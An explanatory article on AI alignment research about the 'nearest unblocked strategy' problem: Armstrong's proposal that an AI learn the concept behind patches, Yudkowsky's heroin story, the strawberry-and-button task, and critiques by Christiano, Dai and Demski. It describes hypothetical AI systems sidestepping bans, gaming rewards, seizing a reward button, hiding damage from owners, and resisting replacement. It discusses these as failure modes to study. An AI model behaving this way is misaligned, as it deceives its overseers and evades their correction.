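# Stuart Armstrong on patching an AI's objective versus learning the concept behind the patches

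## Why an AI sidesteps specific bans

Stuart Armstrong is an AI safety researcher who co-wrote "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper on building AI systems that accept correction from people, with Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. His post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, dated 23 February 2017 in GreaterWrong's archive of the discussion site LessWrong, contrasts two ways of dealing with an AI that misbehaves. People can forbid each bad behaviour as it turns up, or they can have the AI treat the prohibitions as examples and learn what they have in common.

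Forbidding behaviours one at a time causes trouble in AI systems that maximise an objective, a rule that scores behaviours or outcomes. This rule is also called a reward function or a utility function. When the system does something its designers dislike, or plans to, they can add a patch, which is a ban or penalty aimed at that behaviour. Armstrong described two forms of patch. Designers can keep the objective and add constraints, or they can rewrite the objective so that the bad behaviour no longer scores highest. He thought the two were much alike and wrote mostly about constraints. His simplest case is a cleaning robot that learns not to break white vases and then breaks a blue one. Breaking the blue vase is the nearest unblocked strategy, the most similar behaviour that the ban does not cover.

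Designers need patches because an objective is usually a proxy that only partly matches what people want. A cleaning robot, for example, might be scored on the dust it removes but not on damage to the furniture. Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real aim once someone optimises it strongly. A patch fixes only the gap that somebody noticed, and the AI goes on optimising a proxy that is otherwise unchanged.

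Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the problem and described it in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a now-defunct website for collaborative explanations. The index Arbital's *By Editor* lists the article under his name, and LessWrong's revision history preserves an earlier version titled "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor". He most likely wrote it between March 2015 and February 2017. The site's main page, Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), dates from 30 March 2015, LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the site's alignment articles to around 2015 to 2017, and Armstrong was already using the name in February 2017.

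### The happiness story

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI whose objective is to produce human happiness, defined in terms of human brain states. He assumes its programmers are lucky enough to have a definition that keeps the AI from building the smallest brains capable of bliss and needing the fewest resources. He also assumes that they can see its plans before it acts, and that it is not yet clever enough to deceive them or stop them from editing its objective.

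At first the AI organises files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers improve it and give it more computing power. It can then conceive of more options, including giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so. The programmers notice in time and attach a penalty of 100 utilons (units of utility) to any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans. Then the AI becomes slightly smarter, and the same thing happens several more times.

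| What the AI plans next | What the programmers add |
|---|---|
| Giving people cocaine | Penalties for cocaine, marijuana and the rest of the schedule of prohibited drugs |
| Researching a new happiness drug that is on no list | A category for the AI forcibly giving humans any psychoactive drug |
| Building a separate system to administer heroin | An extension to machine systems in general |
| Paying humans to administer heroin | An extension to all non-voluntary use of happiness-producing drugs, adjusted so that the AI does not try to shut the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
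| Running an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily | A penalty of 100 for AIs persuading humans to use drugs |

After the last of these patches, the AI goes back to the landladies' garbage, and all seems well. It grows more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds the option of altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and looking after the twitching bodies. The penalties do not apply because nobody administers a drug or persuades anyone to take one.

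Yudkowsky wrote the pattern in symbols. At round i the AI has an objective Uᵢ, and the best option it can reach under that objective is Xᵢ, which the humans consider undesirable. They devise a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it and add the penalty to the objective:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Pᵢ is negative for the behaviours it covers and zero for all others. For a time, the best option under Uᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable. Then the AI's options expand again, and the new optimum Xᵢ₊₁ is very similar to Xᵢ, changed just enough to avoid Pᵢ.

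The pattern is dangerous because the AI behaves acceptably for a while in each round. The programmers add a patch, watch the AI behave well, and conclude that the patch worked. They have no sign that the good behaviour will last only until the AI thinks of the next substitute. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to worry about short-term incentives in AI development, because fixing what is visibly wrong with today's system gives little assurance about the same system after a large gain in capability. He acknowledged in the Arbital article that disaster might be avoided if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users, concealed nothing and accepted every edit, but he did not want anyone to rely on that.

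### Why the substitute wins

Suppose an AI's objective gives 130 points for administering heroin, 128 for administering cocaine and 40 for telling jokes (the numbers are invented for illustration). The AI plans to administer heroin. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to 30, below jokes, but the AI then switches to cocaine, which still scores 128. If the programmers penalise cocaine by the same amount, it falls to 28 and the AI moves on to a third drug that scores, say, 90. The AI tells jokes only when the programmers have penalised every substitute that scores above 40.

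A harsher penalty on heroin does not help, because cocaine would still score 128 even if the programmers subtracted a million points from heroin. A 100-point penalty can also be too small for the substitutes they do think of. If a more capable AI invents a drug worth 150, the drug still scores 50 after the usual penalty, which is more than the jokes score.

In general, a neighbour of the banned behaviour wins when sidestepping the ban costs the AI less than switching to the good behaviour. Sidestepping costs 2 points in the example (130 − 128), while switching costs 90 (130 − 40). Write B for the banned behaviour, N for its neighbour and G for the good behaviour, and let U be the objective before the patch. The condition is then

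U(B) − U(N) < U(B) − U(G)

which reduces to U(N) > U(G). The penalty must also exceed the cost of sidestepping. A penalty of 1 point would leave heroin at 129, and the AI would accept the loss and carry on. With a penalty of 100, any detour that costs less than 90 points is worth taking. That leaves plenty of room for the wages, machinery and advertising in Yudkowsky's story, all of which are more trouble than handing out heroin directly and still, by the AI's scoring, far better than jokes.

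Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect a high-scoring neighbour, which the inequality alone does not. The AI was attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored well, and behaviours close to it probably do too. Cocaine and heroin, for example, both produce happy brain states, and the objective rewards those states whichever drug produces them. The AI takes the best remaining option regardless of its distance from the ban, but that option is usually nearby because nearby behaviours share whatever made the banned one score well. This is only a tendency. If scores dropped steeply just outside the ban, the AI might do something quite different, and possibly harmless. Armstrong therefore claimed only that the AI will "often" pick something close to the banned strategy and "maybe just as dangerous".

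An AI can sidestep a ban without malice. In the earlier version that LessWrong preserves, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a neutral genie that follows the definitions in its stated goals and has no other goals. It neither loves nor hates the person instructing it, and it has no secret preference for heroin. When a ban removes its top-ranked option, it takes the next one. The programmer's intent in writing the ban does not affect the ranking unless somebody has built the genie to care about it.

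Yudkowsky compared this behaviour to how some economic actors treat laws, though he conceded that humans make a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. These actors expect no punishment so long as they keep to the letter of the law, and when lawmakers prohibit a profitable practice, they very often replace it with one that barely complies. The comparison supports only the conclusion that the pattern can occur in real agents as well as in idealised maximisers. A commenter on Armstrong's post offered a machine example, the program Eurisko, which found loopholes in the changing rules of a naval wargame.

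### When the problem arises

Yudkowsky listed three preconditions for bans to fail in this way, and two board games show what happens when one of them is missing.

An AI will sidestep a specific ban only if it chooses by consequences, or runs some other search in which a similar option can meet the same criterion as the blocked one. If it favors heroin because heroin leads to happiness, then anything else that leads to happiness is a candidate once heroin is unavailable. A program that carried out a fixed list of instructions would have no such criterion, so it would not search for a replacement if an instruction were deleted.

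The search must also take place in a rich domain, one with so many options near the banned one that people cannot be sure they have described all the relevant ones. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a person can check all nine squares. Suppose a program's objective penalises playing in the centre. The ban works because no other square is equivalent: the centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each side square on two. Nobody can check all the world's chemicals, machines and business arrangements, and a ban on heroin very likely leaves some other chemical or trick that is strategically almost equivalent.

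Finally, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what is valuable in the domain. Chess is rich, since human players cannot identify the winning moves with certainty, yet chess programs do not need endless patches because the rules define checkmate exactly. A program that searches for checkmate is searching for what its designers want, so the strange moves it finds are good chess. Yudkowsky added a case where an exact definition of winning does not prevent the problem. An early, weak chess program keeps blundering by moving its queen to the right edge of the board, because of some odd flaw in how it chooses moves. If the programmers forbid that, the same flaw may well lead it to move the queen to the left edge.

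Human happiness, and human values more broadly, have no equivalent of checkmate in chess. An AI could obey the instruction "do X, but not low-value X" if its goals already included everything people value, which Yudkowsky called full coverage. He thought human values were too complex for one instruction or a handful of patches to achieve this, and he doubted that labelled examples would be enough either.

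Yudkowsky called problems of this kind patch-resistant. Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines these as problems that most simple solutions will fail to remove and will just regenerate somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. As LessWrong's copy of the definition explains, someone who applies the label to the nearest unblocked strategy believes that a goal system with full coverage is possible and would remove most cases of the problem, but that nobody yet knows how to build one. Until somebody does, Yudkowsky preferred that programmers let an AI act only within conservative categories of approved strategies, instead of anywhere in a constantly growing space minus a list of exclusions. A newly conceived drug would then start out forbidden rather than allowed.

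### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, commented under the Arbital article. He found the reasoning basically sensible but took it as a *reductio* against building AI by giving a system an explicit, directly defined goal. He argued that any design with the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem is probably unworkable for many other reasons too. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise one thing while ruling out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because such a system "looks totally doomed". He saw a rule of the form "do X but not Y" as another ad hoc proxy for human values, and he expected reasonable people to work on designs that were workable, or at least unworkable for subtle reasons. He was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything.

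Yudkowsky suggested that they disagreed about whether advanced agents will choose by consequences, or maximise anything at all, over a rich space of options. He thought they would. He guessed that Christiano thought otherwise because of "approval agents", a design in which the AI takes whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky expected that such agents would also turn out to maximise over a rich space once somebody spelled out the architecture. If so, moving away from explicit goals doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that searches for the most approvable action can find one that exploits a gap in the overseer's judgement. He also said he would state in the article that the problem depends on this kind of search, in a rich domain where nobody can hardcode values precisely, and the article now lists those preconditions.

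Christiano's expectation about designers has held up only in part. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents a method that keeps a list of penalties against reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A judge checks each penalty against individual responses, and the list gains a new penalty only if it targets a behaviour clearly different from those already covered. The underlying reward is a model of people's preferences, in line with Christiano's view that nobody should try to write the whole objective down, but the patches added to it are explicit.

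*RLVP* (2026) describes another training method with penalties, in this case for specific actions that a machine can check, such as executing a destructive command. When the researchers trained a system on the penalty without a reward for completing the task, its success rate fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing useful is an easy way to avoid penalties. The reward for results therefore has to stay, but in Yudkowsky's argument that reward is what makes substitutes attractive. *RLVP* therefore pairs each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good action. In the invented numbers above, a 90-point credit would raise jokes from 40 to 130, ahead of cocaine, without any ban on cocaine, at least until the AI thought of something that scored higher.

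## Armstrong's proposal: learn what the bans have in common

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the owners of the cleaning robot add a patch each time it breaks a vase. After several runs, they have banned breaking white, blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases, and black vases with cloisonné enamel, but the robot is still free to break a green one. Armstrong suggested instead giving the robot the list of bans as examples and having it work out what general behaviour the owners want to prevent. It might then conclude that it shouldn't break any vases.

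The robot has to do some learning of this kind to obey even the first patch. The ban on breaking white vases applies at all times, in all places and in any lighting, and a white vase can look yellow under a lamp and grey at dusk. A robot that only matched camera images to a picture of the vase it broke might not recognise an identical vase in the next room. Designers who write "white vase" therefore already rely on the robot to generalise beyond the cases it has seen. Armstrong wanted it to generalise further, to vases of every colour.

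Armstrong hoped the method would also work for much less obvious cases. His second list has four patches: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, and don't obey human orders when the human is drunk. Ideally, the AI would use patches like these to infer very different restrictions, such as "Don't imprison small children."

A cleaning robot could have a reason to lock a toddler in a bedroom, such as keeping crumbs off the kitchen floor. None of the four patches mentions children or confinement. The rule "don't damage things" would cover the vases, the paintings and arguably the cat, but not the child, because locking a door damages nothing. It also wouldn't cover the patch about drunken orders, from which the AI could learn that what people say may differ from what they want. To infer from the patches that it shouldn't lock up the child, the AI would need an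 idea broad enough to cover all four, perhaps "don't do what people would object to if they were sober and knew about it". It would also need to know a good deal about children.

Armstrong left open whether people could supply enough example patches for the AI to learn or deduce most of the others they would want. He also asked whether it could do so without simply learning "Manipulate the human", and called this one of the big questions for reward learning, in which an AI infers its objective from feedback, examples or behaviour. If the AI learned to manipulate its owners, they might complain little and so add few new patches, and they could mistake it for an AI that had learned the right restrictions.

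### The strawberry task

The proposal builds on *Emergency learning* (Armstrong, 2017), posted less than four weeks earlier, on 28 January 2017. In that post, Armstrong considered what he would do if he knew that superintelligent AI was six months away. He would probably spend a month clarifying old ideas and, if that produced no new approach, try to get something like the following to work.

An AI that learns from rewards has to move a strawberry safely onto a plate. A person sits nearby, inspects its behaviour and presses a button to reward it. The trouble is that the reward comes from the button press, whether or not the strawberry has moved safely. A superintelligent AI could probably take control of the button or the person, and an AI that maximised this reward would have to do so. Armstrong wanted the AI to learn instead what the reward signal "should be", using five categories of example:

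- Simple examples, in which the AI completes the task or fails and gets the appropriate reward. It stays in its room, and the person is sober, rested and free of its influence.
- Dubious examples, in which the AI gets a reward that it may not deserve, because the person was drunk, slipped, or wanted to go home. Each has a score from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that the reward was legitimate, 0 that it was random, and −1 that the AI should treat it as the opposite of a reward.
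- Extreme negative examples, in which the AI brings about the reward by illegitimate means. It might make the person drunk, fuse the button, or play a tape that convinces the person that the area is haunted. These count as negative even though the reward arrives.
- Hypothetical negative examples, which people describe to the AI without acting them out, such as killing the person or launching subagents to seize the button.
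- Properties of the examples as a whole, which Armstrong was unsure whether to treat as examples or as features of the learning process.

If involving the superintelligent AI in making the examples was too dangerous, a simpler version could make them, and the superintelligent one would train on them offline.

Armstrong considered two ways of using the negative examples. The first was to tell the AI to maximise reward while avoiding everything on the list. This would lead to the nearest unblocked strategy again, because people have too little time, intelligence and imagination to list all the dangerous strategies, and some would be too dangerous even to contemplate. The second was to have the AI learn what the examples have in common, which he thought made the situation look "less dire". An AI that avoids only the listed strategies is overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning where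 a system learns the particular training examples instead of the pattern they share. A system trained on photographs of cats should recognise a new photograph of a cat even if it doesn't closely resemble any of the old ones, and a system trained on examples of cheating might recognise a new way to cheat.

Armstrong illustrated a weakness in this answer with cats of different colours. If every cat in the training photographs is black, it is unclear how the system will classify a white one, because it may have learned either what a cat is or that cats are black.

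Armstrong pictured the possible behaviours as points in a space with many dimensions. The good behaviours form a compact region, which roughly means that it has edges and doesn't extend to infinity. The AI could learn where the edges are from negative examples packed tightly around the region, but people can't think of enough of them, or of examples spread widely through the space. The examples are therefore likely to vary along only a few dimensions, just as the photographs of black cats vary in pose and background but never in colour.

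A small invented case makes the difficulty exact. Describe each behaviour by three numbers, x, y and z, and suppose that the good behaviours are the points inside a ball of radius 1:

x² + y² + z² ≤ 1

Let z measure how much the AI influences the person who judges it, and suppose that z is 0 in every example because nobody thought of varying it. The simpler rule

x² + y² ≤ 1

then classifies every example correctly, however many there are. It describes an endless cylinder, though, so it also permits behaviours with z = 1,000. If the AI can score higher by raising z, the learned rule gives it no reason to stop.

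Armstrong meant his fifth category to address this problem. If people also tell the learner that the good region is compact, they rule out the cylinder. They still haven't identified the ball, because a cigar-shaped region that stretches to z = 1,000 is also compact and fits the same examples. He accepted that there might be no good method of finding the region from examples like these, but thought there was "probably a best method", given what people know.

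Armstrong wanted to add other knowledge about how AI systems fail. If the AI uses different approaches for different people, it has likely failed, perhaps because it is manipulating them instead of working on the strawberry. It is also a bad sign if the AI would hack the human whatever task it was given. These signs are not specific acts, so they would not fit easily into a list of bans.

Armstrong thought the approach had potential as an emergency measure, though he was far from certain it would work. He expected it to be safer for preventing extreme or manipulative actions than for guiding an AI in unusual situations. People can give many examples of an AI not taking over the world, but have much less idea what running the world well would mean.

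### Several rules fit the same bans

The vase example has the same weakness as the black cats. Suppose the owner bans breaking white, blue and red vases, and the robot obeys those bans exactly and uses a learned rule for everything else. The rule might be to break no vases, to break nothing valuable, or to do nothing the owner will notice. All three fit the incidents that led to the bans, since each time the robot broke a valuable vase and the owner noticed. The overfitted rule, which forbids nothing beyond the three bans, also fits those incidents.

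| What the robot does next | Only the three bans | Break no vases | Break nothing valuable | Do nothing the owner will notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a valuable green vase in front of the owner | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Breaks a laptop in front of the owner | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Breaks a worthless green vase in front of the owner | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
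| Breaks a valuable green vase and hides the pieces | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Cleans the floor so well that the owner notices | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The three bans don't settle any of these five cases. Each case could be allowed or forbidden, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, four of which are shown in the table. With n unsettled cases there are 2ⁿ combinations. Since the bans fit all of them, the combination the robot ends up with depends on which kinds of rule it tends to learn.

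A further ban on breaking laptops would be evidence against the first two rules, since both allow it. "Break nothing valuable" and "do nothing the owner will notice" would both still fit, and more bans of the same kind would do little to distinguish them, because owners ban what they notice. If the robot breaks a green vase and successfully hides the pieces, the owner won't add a ban. If the owner praises the clean floor, that is evidence against "do nothing the owner will notice", since the owner noticed the cleaning. But "do nothing that the owner will notice and dislike" is consistent with the praise, and a robot with that rule would still hide the pieces. A robot could therefore learn to deceive its owner from bans that the owner wrote in good faith.

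People can create the missing cases themselves. *Emergency learning* does this with extreme examples in which the AI obtains its reward by trickery, and the result counts as negative. In *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, Armstrong gave similar advice about a system that might be sorting images either by smiles and frowns or by red and blue bars. He suggested running it on a frown with a red bar and a smile with a blue bar, so that the two cues would give different answers. An owner could likewise record the robot with a hidden camera and penalise it for a breakage it had concealed.

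Such tests can distinguish only between rules that somebody has thought to compare. In another of those later comments, Armstrong described a method that gives part of this work to the AI. The AI would generate several ways to extend its reward data to new situations, including some that humans could survive. A further step would select among them, but the method still needs a good way to do that.

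### Objections to learning from bans

In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky doubted labelled examples because a single word can hide a lot of complexity. The set of molecules covered by "poisonous" has a very complicated shape, but people who use the word reduce all that chemistry to a single scale. He thought they do something similar when they expect an AI to find "do X, only not weird low-value X" easy to follow, and call it perverse if it keeps finding new low-value versions. If human values are as complex as he believed, "low-value" involves far more detail than a set of examples written by people is likely to cover.

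Armstrong's point about examples that vary along few dimensions concedes much of this. But he only hoped that an AI could learn most of the other patches people would want, and in the emergency case he mainly wanted to prevent extreme actions. The number of examples needed also depends on what the learner already knows. A toxicologist who is told that three substances are poisonous doesn't have to work out the concept of poison from those three molecules. If an AI already has a good concept of harm, the examples only have to show which of its concepts is meant. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for such an AI, but the AI could still choose the wrong concept.

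A commenter called tristanm was more hopeful about which rule an AI would learn. Computer vision systems often generalise well to new images, even when they are large enough to memorise their training data. The commenter suggested that a model which memorises examples tends to be more complex than one which generalises, and that gradient descent, the usual training method, has to adjust a network further to reach the complex one. Training would therefore reach something close to the simplest fitting rule first. If that holds for bans, a robot should learn "don't break vases" before it learns a list of colours. An AI that was unsure of its reward function and modelled it in the same smooth way would also assign similar rewards to similar actions, so it would expect an action close to a banned one to be bad too. The commenter did not know whether any of this would hold for systems with practically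 unlimited capacity and optimisation power.

Another commenter replied that the argument works well when the unwanted rule is more complicated than the intended one, as with the vases, and "fails terribly" when the unwanted rule is simpler. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from humans pressing the button" will often be the simplest rule that fits the data. An AI that learned this rule would have reason to seize the button.

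In the strawberry task, the rule "the AI gets a reward when the button is pressed" fits some of the data better than the intended rule, "the AI gets a reward for moving the strawberry safely." When a drunk or careless person rewards a failed attempt, only the button rule predicts the reward. Armstrong's scores for dubious and extreme examples are a sensible correction, since they mark some button presses as illegitimate. But the AI could still learn to pursue whatever the people assigning the scores would mark as positive, and it might then try to manipulate them. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), which Armstrong later co-wrote with Sören Mindermann, is about the limits of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

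A commenter on *Emergency learning* rejected the worry about the button because "reward is not the optimization target". On this view, rewards strengthen whatever tendencies led to them, and an AI trained with rewards need not end up wanting reward. It might want strawberries on plates and have no interest in the button. When Armstrong later discussed a similar argument, he took it to mean that training in a limited environment, where reward goes along with another goal such as picking up trash, could produce several different policies. If so, the AI may avoid learning the button rule, but nothing guarantees that it learns the intended one. A later post, *reward button alignment*, is more pessimistic. It argues that if an AI formed an odd idea of what is good from past button presses, it would find the results unsatisfying unless somebody actually pressed the button, and would learn this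 after a few repetitions. That argument assumes that the AI keeps learning from the button after forming its first idea of what is good.

The commenter tristanm also worried that an AI able to compute its own reward function might alter the concepts its reward depends on, for example by redefining happiness as something easier to produce. The same critic answered that an AI that really aims at human happiness would use its current concept of happiness to judge whether such a change was an improvement. The critic accepted that a badly designed AI could still alter its concepts in this way. Armstrong later described a related danger for AI systems whose goals consist of words. "Ensure human flourishing" becomes much easier to achieve if the AI can let the meanings of those words change. Another participant in that discussion replied that this happens only if the part of the system that pursues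 the goal also controls the part that interprets it.

Another commenter on the vase post thought that Armstrong had made the patches unrealistically narrow. When a grandfather yells at a child for breaking a white vase while sweeping the shop, the child doesn't conclude that breaking other things is acceptable. The grandfather might also teach the child to sweep in a way that endangers less of the merchandise. The commenter argued that even with early chatbots, the people who write patches know the system well enough to write fairly general ones or to fix the model itself. Armstrong replied that his patches were meant to illustrate the point, not to be realistic.

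That reply is partly right, because broader patches do help. But the programmers in Yudkowsky's happiness story also broadened their categories repeatedly, and the AI still found something outside them. The child in the shop generalises from one scolding because he already knows that shopkeepers value their stock. Armstrong hoped an AI could bring this kind of knowledge to its patches.

Armstrong appears to have changed his mind about the post. Someone accepted the criticism of tristanm's comment and described the text as "an old post that I don't really agree with any more". The writer was almost certainly Armstrong, because the critic answered as if speaking to the post's author. The critic had aimed the button objection at tristanm and would have expected Armstrong to agree with it even when he wrote the post, so the remark should not be read as an admission that the objection had refuted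 him. The critic then asked which of the post's ideas he no longer endorsed, and the thread contains no answer.

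## The 2019 model: bans as evidence about what people value

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, written two years after the vase post, Armstrong (2019) proposed replacing the instruction "avoid X" with "I am telling you to avoid X". The second wording also gives the AI information about the speaker, which it can use to infer what else they might object to and how much they have probably left out. A cleaning robot may not know whether its owner cares about vases, valuables or something else, but it can act on a reasonable guess that some of the things in its way matter.

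### What people want and what they manage to write down

Armstrong used U for the utility function that captures what people want, W for their best attempt to specify it, and Δ (delta) for how far W may miss. The AI's objective V combines the last two:

V = W + Δ

If people knew the exact error, they would correct W. So Δ has to describe the errors they might have made and how likely each one is.

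An ordinary Goodhart problem involves a principal, such as a company's owners, and an agent, such as its manager. Both know roughly what a successful company is, but success is hard to measure, so the owners judge the manager by the share price. The manager has other aims, which this measure is meant to keep in check. If the owners added all their doubts and qualifications to it, a manager who knew the business better than they did would only have more room to cheat.

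Armstrong thought the case of an AI was different because U is hard to define rather than hard to measure, and because V is the AI's own goal. An AI that wants to maximise V has no reason to exploit uncertainty about V, so people can give it V as their best guess at U, along with what they know about V's faults. This assumes that the AI adopts the goal its designers write. Critics who distinguish an AI's rewards from its actual aims would dispute that.

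He again compared patches to the photographs used to train an image classifier. Since classifiers can learn a general idea of a dog from photographs, he wondered whether an AI could learn "friendliness" the same way, from people's attempts to define it.

### The gridworld

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid has to reach a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it spends anywhere else. With no other penalty, it runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over babies, so the robot goes around the baby but crushes some vases, which people also value.

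Suppose the robot instead takes the baby as one example of the important things it shouldn't crush. It now faces a grid with six types of object whose value it doesn't know. Nobody has labelled them, but people have labelled other objects, and the robot extrapolates from those. It concludes that people typically value about one object in six, and that a valued object is worth a tenth as much as a baby, or 10 points. The best route takes nine turns and crosses two objects, so its expected cost is

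9 + 10(2/6) ≈ 12.33

More generally, if people value a fraction p of the objects, crossing an object loses 10p points on average, so a detour around it is worthwhile if it adds fewer than 10p turns.

| Share of objects assumed to matter | Expected cost of crossing one object | Cost of the nine-turn route over two objects | Most extra turns worth spending to avoid one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 0.83 | 10.67 | 0 |
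| 1 in 9 | 1.11 | 11.22 | 1 |
| 1 in 6 | 1.67 | 12.33 | 1 |
| 1 in 3 | 3.33 | 15.67 | 3 |

If the robot believes that people value one in three of the objects, a route over a single object loses 3.33 points plus one per turn, so it beats the nine-turn route if it takes at most 12 turns, three more than before. In Armstrong's grid, the robot switches to such a route. If it believed that people valued more of the objects, or valued some at more than 10 points, it would take the longest and safest route.

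The robot becomes more careful without finding out what any of the objects are. It is still allowed to crush them, because its uncertainty only adds an expected penalty for doing so. If each turn lost the robot 5 points instead of 1, the robot with the one-in-three estimate would cross an object to save a single turn.

The uncertainty must also point in a particular direction. In Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart*, the distribution of possible errors is symmetric, so that any error is as likely as its exact opposite, and Goodhart's law then operates in full. The errors cancel on average, which leaves an AI that maximises expected value with the same plan as if it had only the proxy:

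E[W + Δ] = W + E[Δ] = W

The gridworld avoids this problem because an unknown object is either worthless or worth protecting. If the robot assigned equal probability to people wanting an object crushed and wanting it preserved, it would expect no loss from crushing the object and would drive over it. The information that people tend to leave valuable things off their lists helps the robot avoid this mistake.

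### Learning that people underestimate

People may also misjudge the size of the uncertainty. Armstrong thought they were much better at hindsight ("you shouldn't have crushed the vase") than at listing in advance everything a robot shouldn't do. He compared this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which persists even when people try to allow for it. The remedy for the planning fallacy is to look at how long similar projects took.

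Suppose that people, in hindsight, value one in three of the objects. They first estimate one in twelve, then raise the estimate to one in nine after the robot crushes too many objects. Others repeatedly tell them that they underestimate what they will care about in hindsight, so they raise it to one in six and stay there. The robot has seen each estimate, each correction and the objections that followed, so it can tell that one in six is still too low and goes directly to one in three.

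The robot makes its estimate by comparing what people predicted with what they later complained about, so it relies on their complaints being complete. If it crushes thirty objects and the owner objects to ten, it can estimate one in three. If the owner never finds out about half the breakages, they will object to five, and the robot will estimate one in six. The robot also has to crush things, or watch others do so, before it can make an estimate.

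Armstrong generalised the example into a process. People give the AI their best estimate W and encode the uncertainties they know about. The AI then uses their later behaviour to judge how well they encoded those uncertainties, and adjusts the uncertainties accordingly. It does the same for other types of uncertainty. For instance, people might not mind losing one vase of a kind as long as another survives, or might value certain objects only in pairs. The AI needs a model rich enough to represent such preferences, including ones that nobody has put into words. It only has to recognise that they are possible and roughly how likely they are, not find out which are correct.

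Armstrong acknowledged that some human uncertainty might not fit into the AI's model. He still concluded that if people accounted properly for all their uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, commented under Armstrong's post that he didn't really understand the proposal. He asked whether the encoded uncertainty was a probability distribution over U, over the difference between U and W, or something else. Armstrong replied that the general process was aspirational and underdeveloped. His main point was that Goodhart's law can be defeated in some circumstances. Another commenter, John Maxwell, suggested a concrete version in which the system gets a dataset about human preferences, labeled with probabilities instead of yes or no, and can request the labels it would learn most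 from. Armstrong thought this could work, but worried most about situations unlike the training data, where people might wrongly describe their own uncertainty.

Dai also asked how the AI would notice an uncertainty that people had left out. He imagined a kind of computation that is extremely bad but that W values at zero. If nobody records any doubt about that value, the AI is certain of it and gives every other value a probability of zero. Updating on evidence by Bayes' rule can't change this, because the rule multiplies each prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero. The gridworld avoids the problem because the share of valued objects is already an adjustable number in the robot's model. Armstrong answered that the AI's uncertainty should be wide enough to include a decent U, but he didn't explain how to achieve that.

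Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the original problem would recur with the AI's models of human behaviour. An AI that infers values through such a model may reach absurd conclusions by following it. Giving the AI more models to choose from isn't enough, because the one that predicts people best might describe them particle by particle and contain no values at all. Steiner called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem and thought the AI should judge models by more than their predictions.

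Dai's last objection was that an AI that never settles what people value will use resources on things they might have wanted but don't, and across the resources of the universe the waste could be astronomical. People could limit the waste by shutting the AI down, but then most of the safety would come from their ability to do that. If they couldn't shut it down, the AI might hinder them from working out their own values, because once they had, they would want to replace it.

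Armstrong accepted that the method would never settle everything. He was working on other ways to find people's actual values, and saw this one as a fallback, with a known loss, for avoiding the likely failure of maximising the wrong thing. The loss also looks smaller if human values have diminishing returns, so that a second galaxy's worth of resources adds much less than the first. He didn't directly answer the worry that the AI would resist replacement. He had said earlier in the exchange that this was closer to a design for a low-impact AI, and not a design for a corrigible one, which would accept correction.

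### Demski's objections

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) is a longer reply. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats one form of Goodhart's law. He wrote that he didn't fully understand Armstrong's perspective and did not claim to address the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument directly. He criticised the more general idea that an AI can optimise safely once it represents its uncertainty about the objective.

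Demski saw no obvious reason why optimising a weighted average of slightly wrong objectives should be safe if optimising one of them is dangerous, because the average is also slightly wrong. The average may be closer to the right objective and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he considered that a difference of degree. Many Bayesian guarantees also assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but the right objective may be missing from the AI's list, or people may have no single true utility function.

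Even if the list contains the right objective, the AI may sacrifice it. An objective's weight sets the rate at which the AI trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. For example, if the right objective has a weight of 0.2 and a group of wrong ones has 0.8 (the numbers are invented), the right one isn't guaranteed 20% of the resources.

| Plan | Score on the wrong objectives | Score on the right objective | Weighted sum |
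|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lopsided | 14 | 0 | 11.2 |

The AI chooses the lopsided plan and gives up everything people wanted. Demski noted that in the worst case, an objective is guaranteed consideration only if its weight is above one half. For example, if every objective runs from 0 to 1 and the right one has a weight of 0.6, a plan that fully satisfies it scores at least 0.6, while one that doesn't satisfy it at all scores at most 0.4. He expected real cases to be better because plausible objectives should overlap.

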